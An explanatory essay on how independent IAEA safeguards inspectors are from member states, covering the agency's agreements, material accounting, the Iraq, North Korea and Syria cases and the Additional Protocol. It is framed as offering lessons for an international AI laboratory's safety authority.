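# How Independent IAEA Safeguards Inspectors Are from Member States, and What an International AI Laboratory Could Learn

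## The agency, its inspectors and the agreements they work under

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna with about 180 member states. It promotes civilian uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not turn nuclear material from civilian programmes into weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Most of the agency's inspection work now comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, which requires every party except China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material.

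The inspectors work for an organisation that belongs to the states they inspect, which puts them in an awkward position. An AI laboratory owned jointly by several governments would face the same difficulty if it had an internal safety authority, meaning a body that checks dangerous work and can stop it. How freely the nuclear inspectors can act depends on who decides what inside the agency, and on a set of legal texts that leave some steps to the state and others to the inspectors.

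### Who decides what

All member states sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year. Its seventieth session opened in September 2026 with a speech by the Director General, Rafael Mariano Grossi, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026). The conference approves the budget, admits new members and elects 22 of the 35 states on the Board of Governors. The outgoing Board picks the other 13 from the states most advanced in nuclear technology, so in practice the big nuclear powers never leave it.

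The Board does most of the governing. It meets about five times a year, approves each safeguards agreement, sends the budget to the conference, appoints the Director General with the conference's approval, and votes on whether a state has broken its agreement.

The Director General heads the Secretariat, the agency's staff, and serves four-year terms. He decides where inspectors go, what they ask for and what the agency reports, within the rules set by the Board and the agreements. The inspectors belong to the Department of Safeguards, under Deputy Director General Massimo Aparo. An IAEA brochure with figures up to mid-2024 lists over 275 inspectors in a department of almost 850 people from 95 countries. The inspectors spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field, or roughly 50 days each, and the rest of the work happens at desks and in laboratories.

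### Four layers of law

The agency's safeguards rest on its founding treaty, the Statute, which authorises it to "establish and administer safeguards". Joining the agency does not by itself oblige a state to admit inspectors. The agency's older rulebook, INFCIRC/66 (1968), reprinted in NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), states that its provisions bind a state only once a safeguards agreement that incorporates them enters into force.

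NPT parties without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which follows a model text called INFCIRC/153. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, and the agency has both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all of it. States with little or no nuclear material can add a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the agreement's working provisions. States outside this group have narrower agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have item-specific agreements based on INFCIRC/66, which cover only the material, plants and equipment they list. The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements, under which they offer certain civilian facilities and the agency selects some of them to inspect.

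A comprehensive agreement is fairly short and leaves the practical detail, including much of what inspectors can do day to day, to a third layer, the Subsidiary Arrangements. These have a general part for the whole state and an attachment for each facility, and they specify details such as the form and timing of reports and where in a plant inspectors may take measurements. The Secretariat and the state negotiate them and can change them without amending the agreement.

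The Additional Protocol adds to a state's safeguards agreement. The Board approved the model text, INFCIRC/540, in 1997 after Iraq's secret programme came to light. States that sign the protocol must report on more of their nuclear activities, including some that involve no nuclear material, and give inspectors access to more places. Signing is voluntary, but a state with a comprehensive agreement must accept all of the protocol's measures if it signs, while other states may choose which to accept.

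Inspectors produce information, and none of the four layers lets them give orders. Under INFCIRC/66 they may neither operate a facility nor direct its staff, and INFCIRC/153 repeats the ban. INFCIRC/66, the older text, goes further by barring the agency from asking a state to stop building or running a plant unless the Board explicitly decides to. It also requires the agency to keep inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards.

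### How much material, and how fast

Inspectors cannot look for every missing gram, so the agency works towards two numbers. One is the significant quantity, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022 edition) defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded. It allows for losses in processing, so it is larger than the amount that ends up in a weapon. For plutonium, the significant quantity is 8 kg, while the Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kg.

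The other is the timeliness goal, the period within which the agency aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity. It roughly matches the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. That takes days or weeks for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, one to three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment first.

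| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium | One month; three months in irradiated fuel |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 | One month; three months in irradiated fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month; three months in irradiated fuel |
| Uranium below 20%, including natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | One year |
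| Thorium | 20 tonnes | One year |

These are planning targets, and missing one proves nothing about the state's conduct, but they do show how serious a gap in verification is. By mid-2026 the agency had gone nearly a year without verifying Iran's stock of enriched uranium. The stock included a large amount of highly enriched uranium, for which the goal is one month. In a Board document on Iran, the IAEA (2026) called verification "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice".

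### One plant through one year

A plant in a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol might make reactor fuel from uranium enriched to 4%. If it handles 500 tonnes of uranium a year, that uranium contains 20,000 kg of uranium-235.

Before any nuclear material arrives at a plant, the state's nuclear authority sends the agency the plant's design information, which covers the layout, the main equipment, the route the material takes through the building and how the operator will measure it. Agency staff study this information, and inspectors then walk through the plant to check that the building matches it. They return in later years to make sure that nobody has altered the plant for another use. The state and the agency use the design information to agree on the plant's attachment to the Subsidiary Arrangements.

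The state is also responsible for the bookkeeping. The operator records every receipt, shipment and loss. The national authority turns these records into accounting reports and must send each month's changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. About once a year the operator halts production, cleans out the lines and counts and weighs all the nuclear material in the building, and the state reports the resulting balance.

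The agency decides when to inspect, within limits. INFCIRC/153 sets a week's notice for routine inspections of a plant like this one, and 24 hours for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. The agency may make some of its routine inspections without notice. It can send only inspectors whom the state has already accepted. The state also has work to do on the day of the inspection. The IAEA's guide for states on facilitating verification (2014) covers escorting the inspectors, clearing their equipment and samples through customs and providing the infrastructure that the equipment needs.

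The agency takes its own measurements. The IAEA's brochure compares this step to a bank audit. The inspector checks the plant's books against the state's reports, and then checks that the material is there. Inspectors count and weigh items and measure their radiation with portable detectors, which leaves the items intact. They also take small samples for chemical analysis at the agency's laboratories in Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, or at one of 25 further laboratories belonging to member states and the European Commission. Swipes of dust can reveal undeclared work, since there should be no traces of plutonium or highly enriched uranium in this plant.

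The annual count ends in a subtraction. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments and other removals) − closing stock.

Suppose the plant starts the year with 2,000 kg of uranium-235, receives 20,000 kg and ships 19,500 kg. Its records should then show a closing stock of 2,500 kg. If the count finds 2,470 kg, 30 kg are unaccounted for. Measurement error alone may explain the gap, because every weighing and assay carries some error. For plants that fabricate uranium fuel, the glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 0.3%, or 60 kg on a throughput of this size. The theft of a full significant quantity, 75 kg, would leave a gap only a little larger than that.

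Arithmetic alone can't protect a large plant, so the agency also installs seals and cameras, which cover part of what the arithmetic misses. A seal on a store of finished fuel shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, and a camera records who moved what, sometimes sending its data straight to Vienna. Together with inspections, they provide continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material is. As long as the record stays unbroken, inspectors don't have to remeasure everything on each visit. They still depend on the state to leave the equipment in place and to let them back in to service it.

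The agency carries out the last stage alone, at its headquarters. Analysts compare the state's reports with inspection results, laboratory findings, satellite images and open literature, and sometimes with information from other governments. According to the agency, most of the information it uses comes from the state itself, and a very small part comes from third parties. If the analysts find an inconsistency, the agency asks the state to explain it and may add work to the next year's plan. The analysts judge the state as a whole, so our fuel plant is only a small part of what they consider.

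### The annual conclusion

Each year the Secretariat draws a conclusion for each state and reports the results to the Board in the Safeguards Implementation Report. The full report is confidential, but the agency publishes a summary, the Safeguards Statement. For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the agency concludes at most that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has an Additional Protocol, the agency can conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which insiders call the broader conclusion.

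The newest statement covers 2025. Its figures, as given in an Egyptian news report, Elbalad News' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, show 190 states under safeguards and conclusions for 179 of them. They divide as follows:

| Agreement | States | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | 63 | Declared material did; evaluation of possible undeclared material continues |
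| Comprehensive, without Additional Protocol | 32 | Declared material did |
| Comprehensive, with the original small quantities protocol | 11 | None |
| Comprehensive, Iran | 1 | None for material at several facilities |
| Item-specific | 3 | Items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer | 5 | Material at selected facilities did, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |

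These lines are based on nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in the same year the agency also used nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 cameras, more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and more than 24,000 seals. Xinhua gives the number of states as 191, which is also the number of agreements the IAEA said were in force in June 2025. The extra state is probably North Korea, which has long shut inspectors out; JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, notes its absence from a table of the previous year's conclusions. The total has since grown because Guinea and Somalia brought agreements into force in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

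The broader conclusion is hard to get, and a state can lose it. The IAEA also drew it for 75 states in 2024, when Morocco joined the list. Rasheed (2026) reports in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* that the United Arab Emirates has now held it for four years. Ukraine has again gone without it because the war keeps inspectors from some of its declared material, although the agency found nothing to suggest a weapons effort in the country.

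Eleven states still have the original small quantities protocol. The Board decided in 2005 that this text was too weak, but replacing it takes an exchange of letters with each state, and the agency cannot force a state to agree. In 2020 Grossi appealed to the 31 states that still had the old text, and by mid-2024 the number had fallen to 18. Starting with its statement for 2024, the agency stopped drawing conclusions for states that kept the old text, and four more states amended theirs during 2025. The timing doesn't prove that they did so because of the change, but withholding a conclusion is one of the few things the Secretariat can do without the state's consent.

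Iran, at the opposite extreme, has the same power. The IAEA (2026) wrote to Tehran on 29 January 2026 that it needed declarations, reports on the affected plants and their material, and access to verify them. Only Iran could provide these, and the agency wrote that without them it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material.

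## What it means for an inspectorate to be independent

An inspectorate is independent to the extent that it can choose its inspections, carry them out and report the results without a state's permission or instruction. For example, a government can withhold permission by refusing an inspector a visa, or give an instruction by asking her to skip a building. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, notes that the same international organisation can have plenty of freedom in its administration and little in its finances.

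Independence is different from impartiality, which means treating like cases alike, though the two are often confused. An inspector may judge fairly even if a government pays their salary, while one who answers to nobody may hold a grudge against a particular country. Still, the two qualities tend to go together. The UN system's standards of conduct, which ITU (2017) sets out for staff of the UN's telecommunications agency, make independence from outside authority a condition of impartiality.

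Legal authority is a separate concept, which Hooghe and Marks (2014), who study how states hand power to international bodies, define as authority that formal rules assign to roles rather than persons, for specified matters. Rules can grant an inspectorate powers it is unable to use. For example, a comprehensive safeguards agreement lets the agency request a special inspection, beyond its routine visits, when a state's information is inadequate. If the state refuses, the agency can only call on it to comply. *An Overview of the Evolution, Operation and Status of Nuclear Safeguards* (Persbo, Mayo and Peterson, 2005) therefore concludes that the power exists only in theory against an uncooperative state.

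Technical competence does not make an inspectorate independent either, because inspectors with the best detectors can still be refused entry to a site. Accountability is harder to separate from independence, because it gives someone power over the inspector. Whether it limits her independence depends mostly on when that power is used. If she only has to justify an inspection afterwards, she still chooses it herself, which she cannot do if she needs approval beforehand. The distinction is less clear if she expects the review to be so harsh that she scales back her plans to avoid it.

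### What Article VII.F leaves open

The IAEA's Statute addresses independence most directly in Article VII.F, under which the Director General and all staff may not "seek or receive instructions from any source external to the Agency". Each member also undertakes not to try to influence them. In the IAEA's *Oath of Office*, which expressly mentions governments, the Director General makes a similar promise not to take outside instructions.

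This stops a minister in one government from giving orders to an inspector, but it does not stop the Board, which is part of the agency. Article VII.B places the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board, so an order that would be improper from one government can become proper when a majority of the Board's 35 members vote for it. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy coordination at the IAEA, told Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that member states fund the agency and instruct its Director General. In his view, the Secretariat carries out safeguards autonomously but develops its methods in consultation with the states.

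A state has little need to instruct inspectors if it can refuse them. Under Article XII, the agency designates inspectors "after consultation with" the state concerned, and comprehensive agreements also require the state's acceptance.

Article VII.F carries no penalty of its own. If a state persistently violates the Statute, the General Conference can suspend its rights by a two-thirds vote, but only if the Board recommends it. Members can also take disputes about the Statute to the International Court of Justice. Both routes require governments to make a formal case about pressure that may have been informal and private. Na's *Grossi, IAEA Director General* reports that Grossi acknowledged in Tehran in August 2020 that the agency faces pressure, but insisted that it did not sway the agency.

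### Six questions

States can influence inspectors at several points, so it is more useful to ask six questions about an inspectorate's independence than to label it "independent" or "not independent".

| Question | What the Statute provides | What states keep |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspectors? | The agency, after consulting the state | Under comprehensive agreements, the right to accept or refuse each inspector |
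| Where may they go? | To all places, data and people relevant to the safeguarded material, at all times | Agreements that narrow routine access; escorts, who may not delay the inspectors |
| What do they know? | The agency can require operating records and call for reports | Other information, which members share as they judge helpful |
| Who pays? | All members, on a scale based on UN principles | Two-thirds votes on the budget; voluntary contributions |
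| Who judges? | Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board | The Board's vote on whether non-compliance has occurred |
| Who enforces? | The Board can curtail assistance, ask for materials back and report to the UN Security Council | Any stronger measure |

The first three questions directly concern whether inspectors can choose and carry out an inspection. Money, judgement and enforcement affect this indirectly. An inspectorate can be independent without the power to punish a state, but if nobody else will punish a state for refusing an inspection either, the state can refuse with few consequences.

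Ways of interfering also differ in how many governments they require and how long they take. A single state can turn an inspector away immediately, while cutting the whole agency's budget takes a two-thirds majority and months of meetings.

### Two imaginary inspectors

Suppose that nobody can instruct an inspector. She has a job for life, her own budget and a duty to publish, but any state can turn her back at the border. She fully satisfies Article VII.F, but by the definition above she is independent only in what she plans and reports, because she can't carry out an inspection that the state dislikes. She can report the refusal, much as the agency told the Board what it could not conclude about Iran, but readers of her report can't tell whether the state is hiding a centrifuge hall or has merely taken offence.

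The definition of independence also needs to cover punishment, because a state that can punish an inspector for her findings has, in effect, a way to instruct her. Suppose another inspector can enter any building at any hour and nobody tells her what to do, but one state pays her whole salary. A literal reading of the definition makes her fully independent. That seems wrong, or at least hasty, because the state may be able to influence her through her pay. If it renews her contract every January after reading her reports, she will soon work out what it wants. She would have little to fear from the state if it had already put ten years' pay into a trust.

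Which state pays an inspector also matters. Other governments will suspect her of going easy on the state she inspects if that state pays her, and of overstating problems if its rival does. Either suspicion makes her reports less valuable, even if she is scrupulous.

People outside an inspectorate may never learn that it softened a paragraph in a report, whereas a refusal to let inspectors into a site leaves dated evidence. This is a reason to worry about government funding of an inspectorate even when no government has openly misused it.

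### Why states delegate and then hold on

Governments create inspectors and then keep many ways to hold them back. Political scientists often explain this with principal-agent theory, taken largely from economics. A principal gives an agent authority to act on its behalf, on conditions, and can take the authority back. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues apply the idea to international organisations in *Delegation under anarchy*. In their account, the principal delegates if it gains more from the agent's work than it loses in "agency losses", meaning the harm from actions it did not want plus the resources spent on contracting with and supervising the agent.

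The gains Hooghe and Marks list include more credible commitments and information that states might not otherwise share. If two neighbouring states have each promised not to build a bomb, but neither trusts the other's word or inspectors, an outside inspectorate can reassure them both only if neither can steer it. Some independence is therefore part of what they want from it. The political scientist Brown (2012), in *Controlling "the Absolute Weapon"*, likewise counts the IAEA's detachment from politics among its benefits to states.

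The same neighbours also fear a mistaken or hostile inspector, so they keep controls. Hawkins and colleagues group these into picking the agent carefully (screening), watching it (monitoring) and punishing it (sanctioning). They also distinguish discretion, the choice of means that the principal deliberately leaves to the agent, from autonomy, the room for independent action that remains once the controls are in place. A commander who tells a lieutenant to take a hill however he likes, then questions every step over the radio, gives him wide discretion but very little autonomy.

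Their own example is the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. They argue that these inspectors, although free to choose sites and methods, had little autonomy because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for specific results. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about the events of 2002 and 2003. The American government wanted the inspectors, including those of the IAEA, to report that Iraq was in material breach of UN resolutions, but despite great efforts it could do very little to change their behaviour or their reports. Tierney argues that this was because the inspectors answered to the Council as a group. A new resolution needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto, which Washington could not secure.

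Tierney's argument is stronger on the point that matters here, because pressure that doesn't change a report isn't control. He concedes that one case can't prove that formal rules always work so well. The protection also had limits. A united Council could have given the inspectors new orders, and the inspectors could not prevent the invasion that followed because they had authority only to monitor.

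Answering to many states therefore protects inspectors from any one of them. Hooghe and Marks would call the inspectors' position delegation, and they contrast it with pooling, in which states make decisions jointly, as they do on the Board. But this protection doesn't apply when inspectors need a state's permission. Much of the IAEA's difficulty arises because a single government can bar an inspector from its country, whereas instructing the Director General takes a majority of the Board.

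The theory explains change over time less well. Brown (2015), in *Nuclear Authority*, argues that the IAEA, which states created to help them cooperate, acquired power over them partly because they kept turning to its politically neutral expertise. Fischer, who helped negotiate the Statute and then worked at the agency for over two decades, observes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept it at a distance when all was well and accepted a larger role for it when things went badly. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 was one such occasion. Neither pattern guarantees that a state will obey once it has decided that the agency is against it, and Iran's recent conduct is evidence against any strong version of Brown's thesis.

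### The case for state control

Defenders of state control can argue from five premises that each state should be able to refuse inspectors, limit where they go and decide what they learn.

A state can appeal to sovereignty, since it decides who enters its territory and Article III.D requires the agency to work "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States". But the same article makes this duty subject to the Statute and to the agreements states have concluded. A state exercises its sovereignty by signing, and it can't later cite sovereignty to escape the terms. The argument has more force before a state signs. Rauf recalled that many states in the Additional Protocol talks objected to some of the proposed powers as an infringement of sovereignty, and the agency did not get everything it had asked for.

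States also have secrets to protect, since an enrichment plant contains technology that competitors would pay for and enemies could use. When the agency was writing its first safeguards rules around 1961, according to Persbo and colleagues, many governments resented the idea of inspectors from possibly hostile countries seeing this technology. In practice, the guidelines kept inspectors to routes and places that the state had picked. Article VII.F forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets, but a rule can't undo a leak. That risk justifies covering a control panel or agreeing on a path around it, but rarely justifies closing the building to inspectors.

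Confidentiality rules don't protect a state from an inspector who spies for her own government, so a state with evidence against a particular inspector has good reason to refuse her. A right to refuse anyone without giving reasons is much broader, because a government that fears discovery can use it while claiming to fear espionage.

Replacing foreign inspectors with friendly ones has drawbacks too. Western European states set up their own inspection system under Euratom, their atomic energy community, and the IAEA did not apply safeguards in the region until 1978. As a result, according to Persbo and colleagues, the Soviet Union and the states of Eastern Europe ruled out international inspectors on their own territory, and Moscow lost the chance to check on West Germany, the country it mistrusted most.

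The accountability premise rests on the harm that inspectors can do. A false accusation may lead to sanctions or war, and no voter chose the person who made it. Rauf noted that an attack on Iran in June 2025 came within two weeks of an IAEA report. He rejected the inference that the report was the basis for the attack, but he understood why observers might draw it. Inspectors should answer to someone, but if they answer to the state under inspection, that state becomes the judge in its own case. Review by the Board avoids this but introduces some partisanship. Rauf described Western governments emphasizing Iran's failures to cooperate, while Russia and China emphasized its cooperation.

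The premise about willingness to join is the hardest to dismiss. Inspectors have no rights in a state that stays outside the system, and states may stay outside one that they can't control. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would take charge of every phase of atomic energy and whose inspectors would have broad freedom of access. Persbo and colleagues attribute the plan's failure to Soviet mistrust of Western intentions. A decade later 81 nations unanimously approved the IAEA's Statute, which deferred far more to sovereignty and let states withdraw. This fits Hawkins and colleagues' prediction that states delegate less readily when their preferences diverge.

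But what states will accept can change quickly. The Soviet Union opposed the agency's first safeguards rules in 1961, then said in 1963 that it had always supported the concept. So although the need to attract members explains why states keep some control, it doesn't show that they need a veto over each inspector or visit. Such a veto may attract more members, but states with something to hide have the most reason to use it.

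## Iraq in 1991 and the powers added afterwards

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force from 1972. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been working towards a bomb for about ten years, partly at a site that safeguards inspectors had been visiting.

### Two visits a year to Tuwaitha

Before the war, inspectors went to the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre near Baghdad. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) lists Iraq's main declared facilities there: the Soviet IRT-5000 research reactor, the French Tamuz-2 research reactor, a small fuel fabrication laboratory and a store. They occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Routine inspections didn't cover the centre's other structures, of which there were over 80, because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them. A transcript published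 by PNNL, an American national laboratory, describes inspectors going under heavy escort to only two or three facilities. A high earth bank hid much of the rest. Fischer doubts that more curious inspectors would have learned much more, since only a low flight over the site would have shown the extent of the work.

The agency made only two inspections a year because it counted the material in each reactor separately. Neither reactor held a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, though together they had more than 25 kg. Fischer estimated that counting all the material together would have meant at least four inspections a year.

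The Iraqi government planned to exploit this gap in a crash programme around the time of the war. It would seize the fuel right after one of the two inspections, enrich the Soviet part further and make a single weapon. Iraqi officials admitted this only in 1995, when they told the IAEA that air raids had stopped the work in January 1991. The first post-war inspectors found the declared fuel intact, although Iraq had buried some of it in pits on farmland during the bombing.

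### What the post-war missions found

In April 1991 the UN Security Council told the IAEA to find Iraq's nuclear weapons work and to destroy it, remove it or make it harmless. Inspectors could enter any site without notice, take samples and copy or remove documents. These rights came from the Council and went far beyond those in Iraq's safeguards agreement.

The first team arrived in May and found wrecked buildings stripped of equipment. At Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers, inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was far larger than such work needed. Soon afterwards, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. American veterans of the wartime bomb project studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be magnets for electromagnetic isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that the United States had long since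 abandoned.

The second team searched for the magnets. Guards kept it out of one military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. Thorne recounts that at another camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower while the others argued at the gate, and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two more inspectors drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots during the incident, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

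In July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some of it imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. It had also secretly separated about six grams of plutonium, a tiny fraction of a significant quantity. Later missions, and documents Iraq handed over in 1995, revealed much of the rest.

| Work | Main sites | Progress by 1991 |
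|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | Tarmiya; a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat | Two plants under construction |
| Gas centrifuges | Rashdiya; Al Furat | Development work, and a factory intended to make the machines |
| Chemical enrichment | Tuwaitha | Laboratory work, meant to supply the electromagnetic plants |
| Gaseous diffusion | Rashdiya | A successful barrier, the key component |
| Weapon design | Al Atheer; offices in Baghdad | Calculations for an implosion bomb, and early work on detonation |

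Estimates of how close Iraq had come to a bomb varied. Rolf Ekeus, who headed the UN commission for Iraq's non-nuclear weapons, thought Iraq could have had enough material for one device within 12 to 18 months. A group of American, Russian, British and French weapon designers who read the captured documents in 1992 reportedly estimated that Iraq was at least three years from a first crude weapon.

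Even with unlimited rights, the inspectors needed years to learn all this. By September 1994 they had made 634 visits to 151 sites, but Iraq maintained until August 1995 that its centrifuge work had taken place at Tuwaitha. That month General Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan, and the government conceded that the work had been at Rashdiya, as the IAEA had long believed.

### Why the earlier inspectors missed it

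Would the inspectors of the 1980s have found Tarmiya if no government had had any influence over them, but their agreement and budget had been the same?

The agreement would still have kept inspectors out of the other buildings at Tuwaitha on an ordinary visit. When states negotiated INFCIRC/153 in 1970 and 1971, they limited the number of routine inspections and confined them to agreed "strategic points" in declared plants. This was a failure of mandate, meaning the task and powers that states had given the agency. Although states had written these limits themselves, they had written them for every country, and nobody had to pressure an inspector to keep her out of those buildings.

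The agency also did less than the agreement allowed. INFCIRC/153 provides for special inspections at undeclared places, but the agency had never tried one. It checked each declared facility on its own and did not ask whether the state had material elsewhere. Rockwood, who worked on safeguards in the agency's legal office from 1985 to 2013, attributes this in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* to practice and to an "ill-founded belief" about the law. Findlay, in *Transforming Nuclear Safeguards Culture*, investigates how the agency's organisational culture may have contributed to the failure. In a talk summarised by the VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, he said that the training and debriefing of inspectors had since improved. The agency itself had also set the counting rule that led to two inspections a year. In these cases, the agency largely failed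 to use independence it already had.

Still, inspectors may stop asking questions that they expect states to resent, and of all the causes, this comes closest to a failure of independence. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, member states had never given the agency the political support or the resources to look for covert plants, and had allowed its budget no real growth since 1985. The Board would plausibly have been reluctant to back a search of Iraq, but this is hard to prove because the Secretariat never asked it to.

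The agency also lacked intelligence from governments, which rarely shared it before 1991 for fear of exposing their sources. Fischer adds that Western governments and the Soviet Union favoured Iraq during its war with Iran, which may have helped Iraq avoid detection. My hypothetical inspectors, free from pressure, would still have had no satellite pictures, and Iraq would have hidden its work from them too. They would probably also have missed Tarmiya, because they would have had no routine right to go there and little reason to ask.

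### Special inspections in practice

In July 1991 the Director General, Hans Blix, told the Board that the agency could find hidden programmes if it had information about where to look, a right to go there at short notice and the Security Council's support. The Board took up the right of access in February 1992, when it reaffirmed that the agency could make special inspections anywhere in a state with a comprehensive agreement. This added no new power, and the Board said that it expected such inspections to be infrequent. (It also asked states that year to report new facilities earlier, under a rule called Code 3.1.)

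If a state refuses such an inspection, the Board can order it to admit the inspectors immediately. If it refuses again, the Board can tell the Security Council that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. The state is legally required to obey the Board's order, but the agency cannot enforce it.

The first attempt went smoothly. In 1992 inspectors visited Romania after its new government told the agency about plutonium that the Ceaușescu regime had secretly separated.

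North Korea was a much harder case. In May 1992 it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation two years earlier. The agency's analyses suggested several operations, and therefore more plutonium, but could not show whether the difference was grams or kilograms. American satellite images then revealed two undeclared structures, camouflaged with trees and other cover, that looked like stores for nuclear waste. Samples of the waste could have shown how much plutonium had been separated. North Korea said the buildings were military and refused a visit, so Blix formally demanded a special inspection, which the Board backed on 25 February 1993.

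North Korea responded in March by announcing that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found the country in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which decided only "to invite" North Korea to comply. In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history. A deal with the United States that October froze the programme but put off access to the two buildings for at least five years. North Korea tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009.

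Blix and the Board had acted quickly, so it's hard to blame this outcome on a lack of independence at headquarters. North Korea's refusal deepened suspicion of its programme, as the designers of the procedure would have expected. But the inspectors still didn't get the samples they needed, and the Council did little to penalise North Korea for refusing.

The agency never tried a special inspection in Syria. In 2007 Israel bombed a building at Deir ez-Zor in the east of the country. Inspectors later found uranium particles there, and satellite images and purchasing records suggested a reactor, but Syria withheld further access. Heinonen (2010), who had just left the agency after running its Department of Safeguards, argued in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* that special inspections were meant for exactly this kind of impasse. The Board found Syria in non-compliance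 in 2011, and the question stayed open for another 15 years.

The Syrian case was settled only after Bashar al-Assad's fall, when the new authorities let inspectors in and, in a letter of 17 July 2026, told the agency about a site that Syria had never declared. Grossi said that his team had to knock down walls to reach the material inside, according to Antena 3's *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear configurat să producă arme*. The material was about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in the form of fuel rods. The agency reaffirmed that the bombed building had been an unfinished reactor, and the Board closed the case on 9 September, according to Shafaq News' *Syria ends 15-year IAEA safeguards dispute* (2026).

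A special inspection in 2010 might not have found the uranium. Heinonen wanted access to Deir ez-Zor and other places that might be connected with it, but inspectors would have needed Assad's consent to enter any of them and would have had to pick the right building. His argument for an inspection is stronger as a case for putting a refusal on the record.

These cases help explain why the agency so rarely uses special inspections. Heinonen complains that the Board's phrase "in rare occasions only" led some people to treat them as a good option in theory that nobody need ever use. He also notes that the agency did not need them in South Korea and Libya, which had both broken their reporting duties but cooperated fully once it investigated. A hostile state can refuse a special inspection, and a Director General who expects a refusal, followed by a weak response from the Council, has good reason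 not to ask, because the attempt would expose the agency's weakness.

### Programme 93+2 and environmental sampling

After North Korea, the Secretariat wanted wider access that didn't require a confrontation each time. In December 1993 the Board endorsed a review called Programme 93+2, after the year it began and the two years it was supposed to take. The Secretariat also wanted to save money, and hoped that better information would let it inspect ordinary power reactors less often.

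The Secretariat split its proposals into two parts. The first part covered steps that the agency could take under existing agreements, and the Board approved it in June 1995. The biggest change was in analysis, as staff began to judge each state as a whole instead of one plant at a time. A state can't opt out of this, but it can dispute the results, and there is now more to dispute. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Findlay's work, the newer methods involve far more qualitative judgement than the older, more numerical ones.

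The IAEA introduced environmental sampling, which includes swiping for dust in plants, under the same existing authority. The isotopes (forms of the same element) in these traces can show what kind of nuclear work left them. The agency had tested this in Iraq, where a team surveyed the main rivers, lakes and canals in 1992 and then took samples twice a year. In 1995 it completed a "clean room" for such samples at its laboratory, because stray dust could spoil the results. Sampling let inspectors learn something about a state's past nuclear work without relying on its records. A state has no right to forbid sampling at places inspectors are already entitled to enter, but elsewhere they must first gain access.

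The Board had also set up a scheme in 1993 for states to report exports and imports of nuclear material, and exports of specified equipment. These reports could reveal plans for a plant before it had any nuclear material, but taking part was voluntary.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The second part of Programme 93+2 needed new legal authority. A committee open to all member states began drafting in 1996 and met 55 times before the Board approved the model text in May 1997. The resulting Additional Protocol addressed several of the gaps that Iraq had exploited:

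- Inspectors can go beyond the agreed strategic points inside a declared plant.
- The state must explain what every building on a nuclear site is for, and inspectors can check.
- The state must report on certain plants that hold no nuclear material, such as factories for enrichment equipment, and give inspectors access to them.

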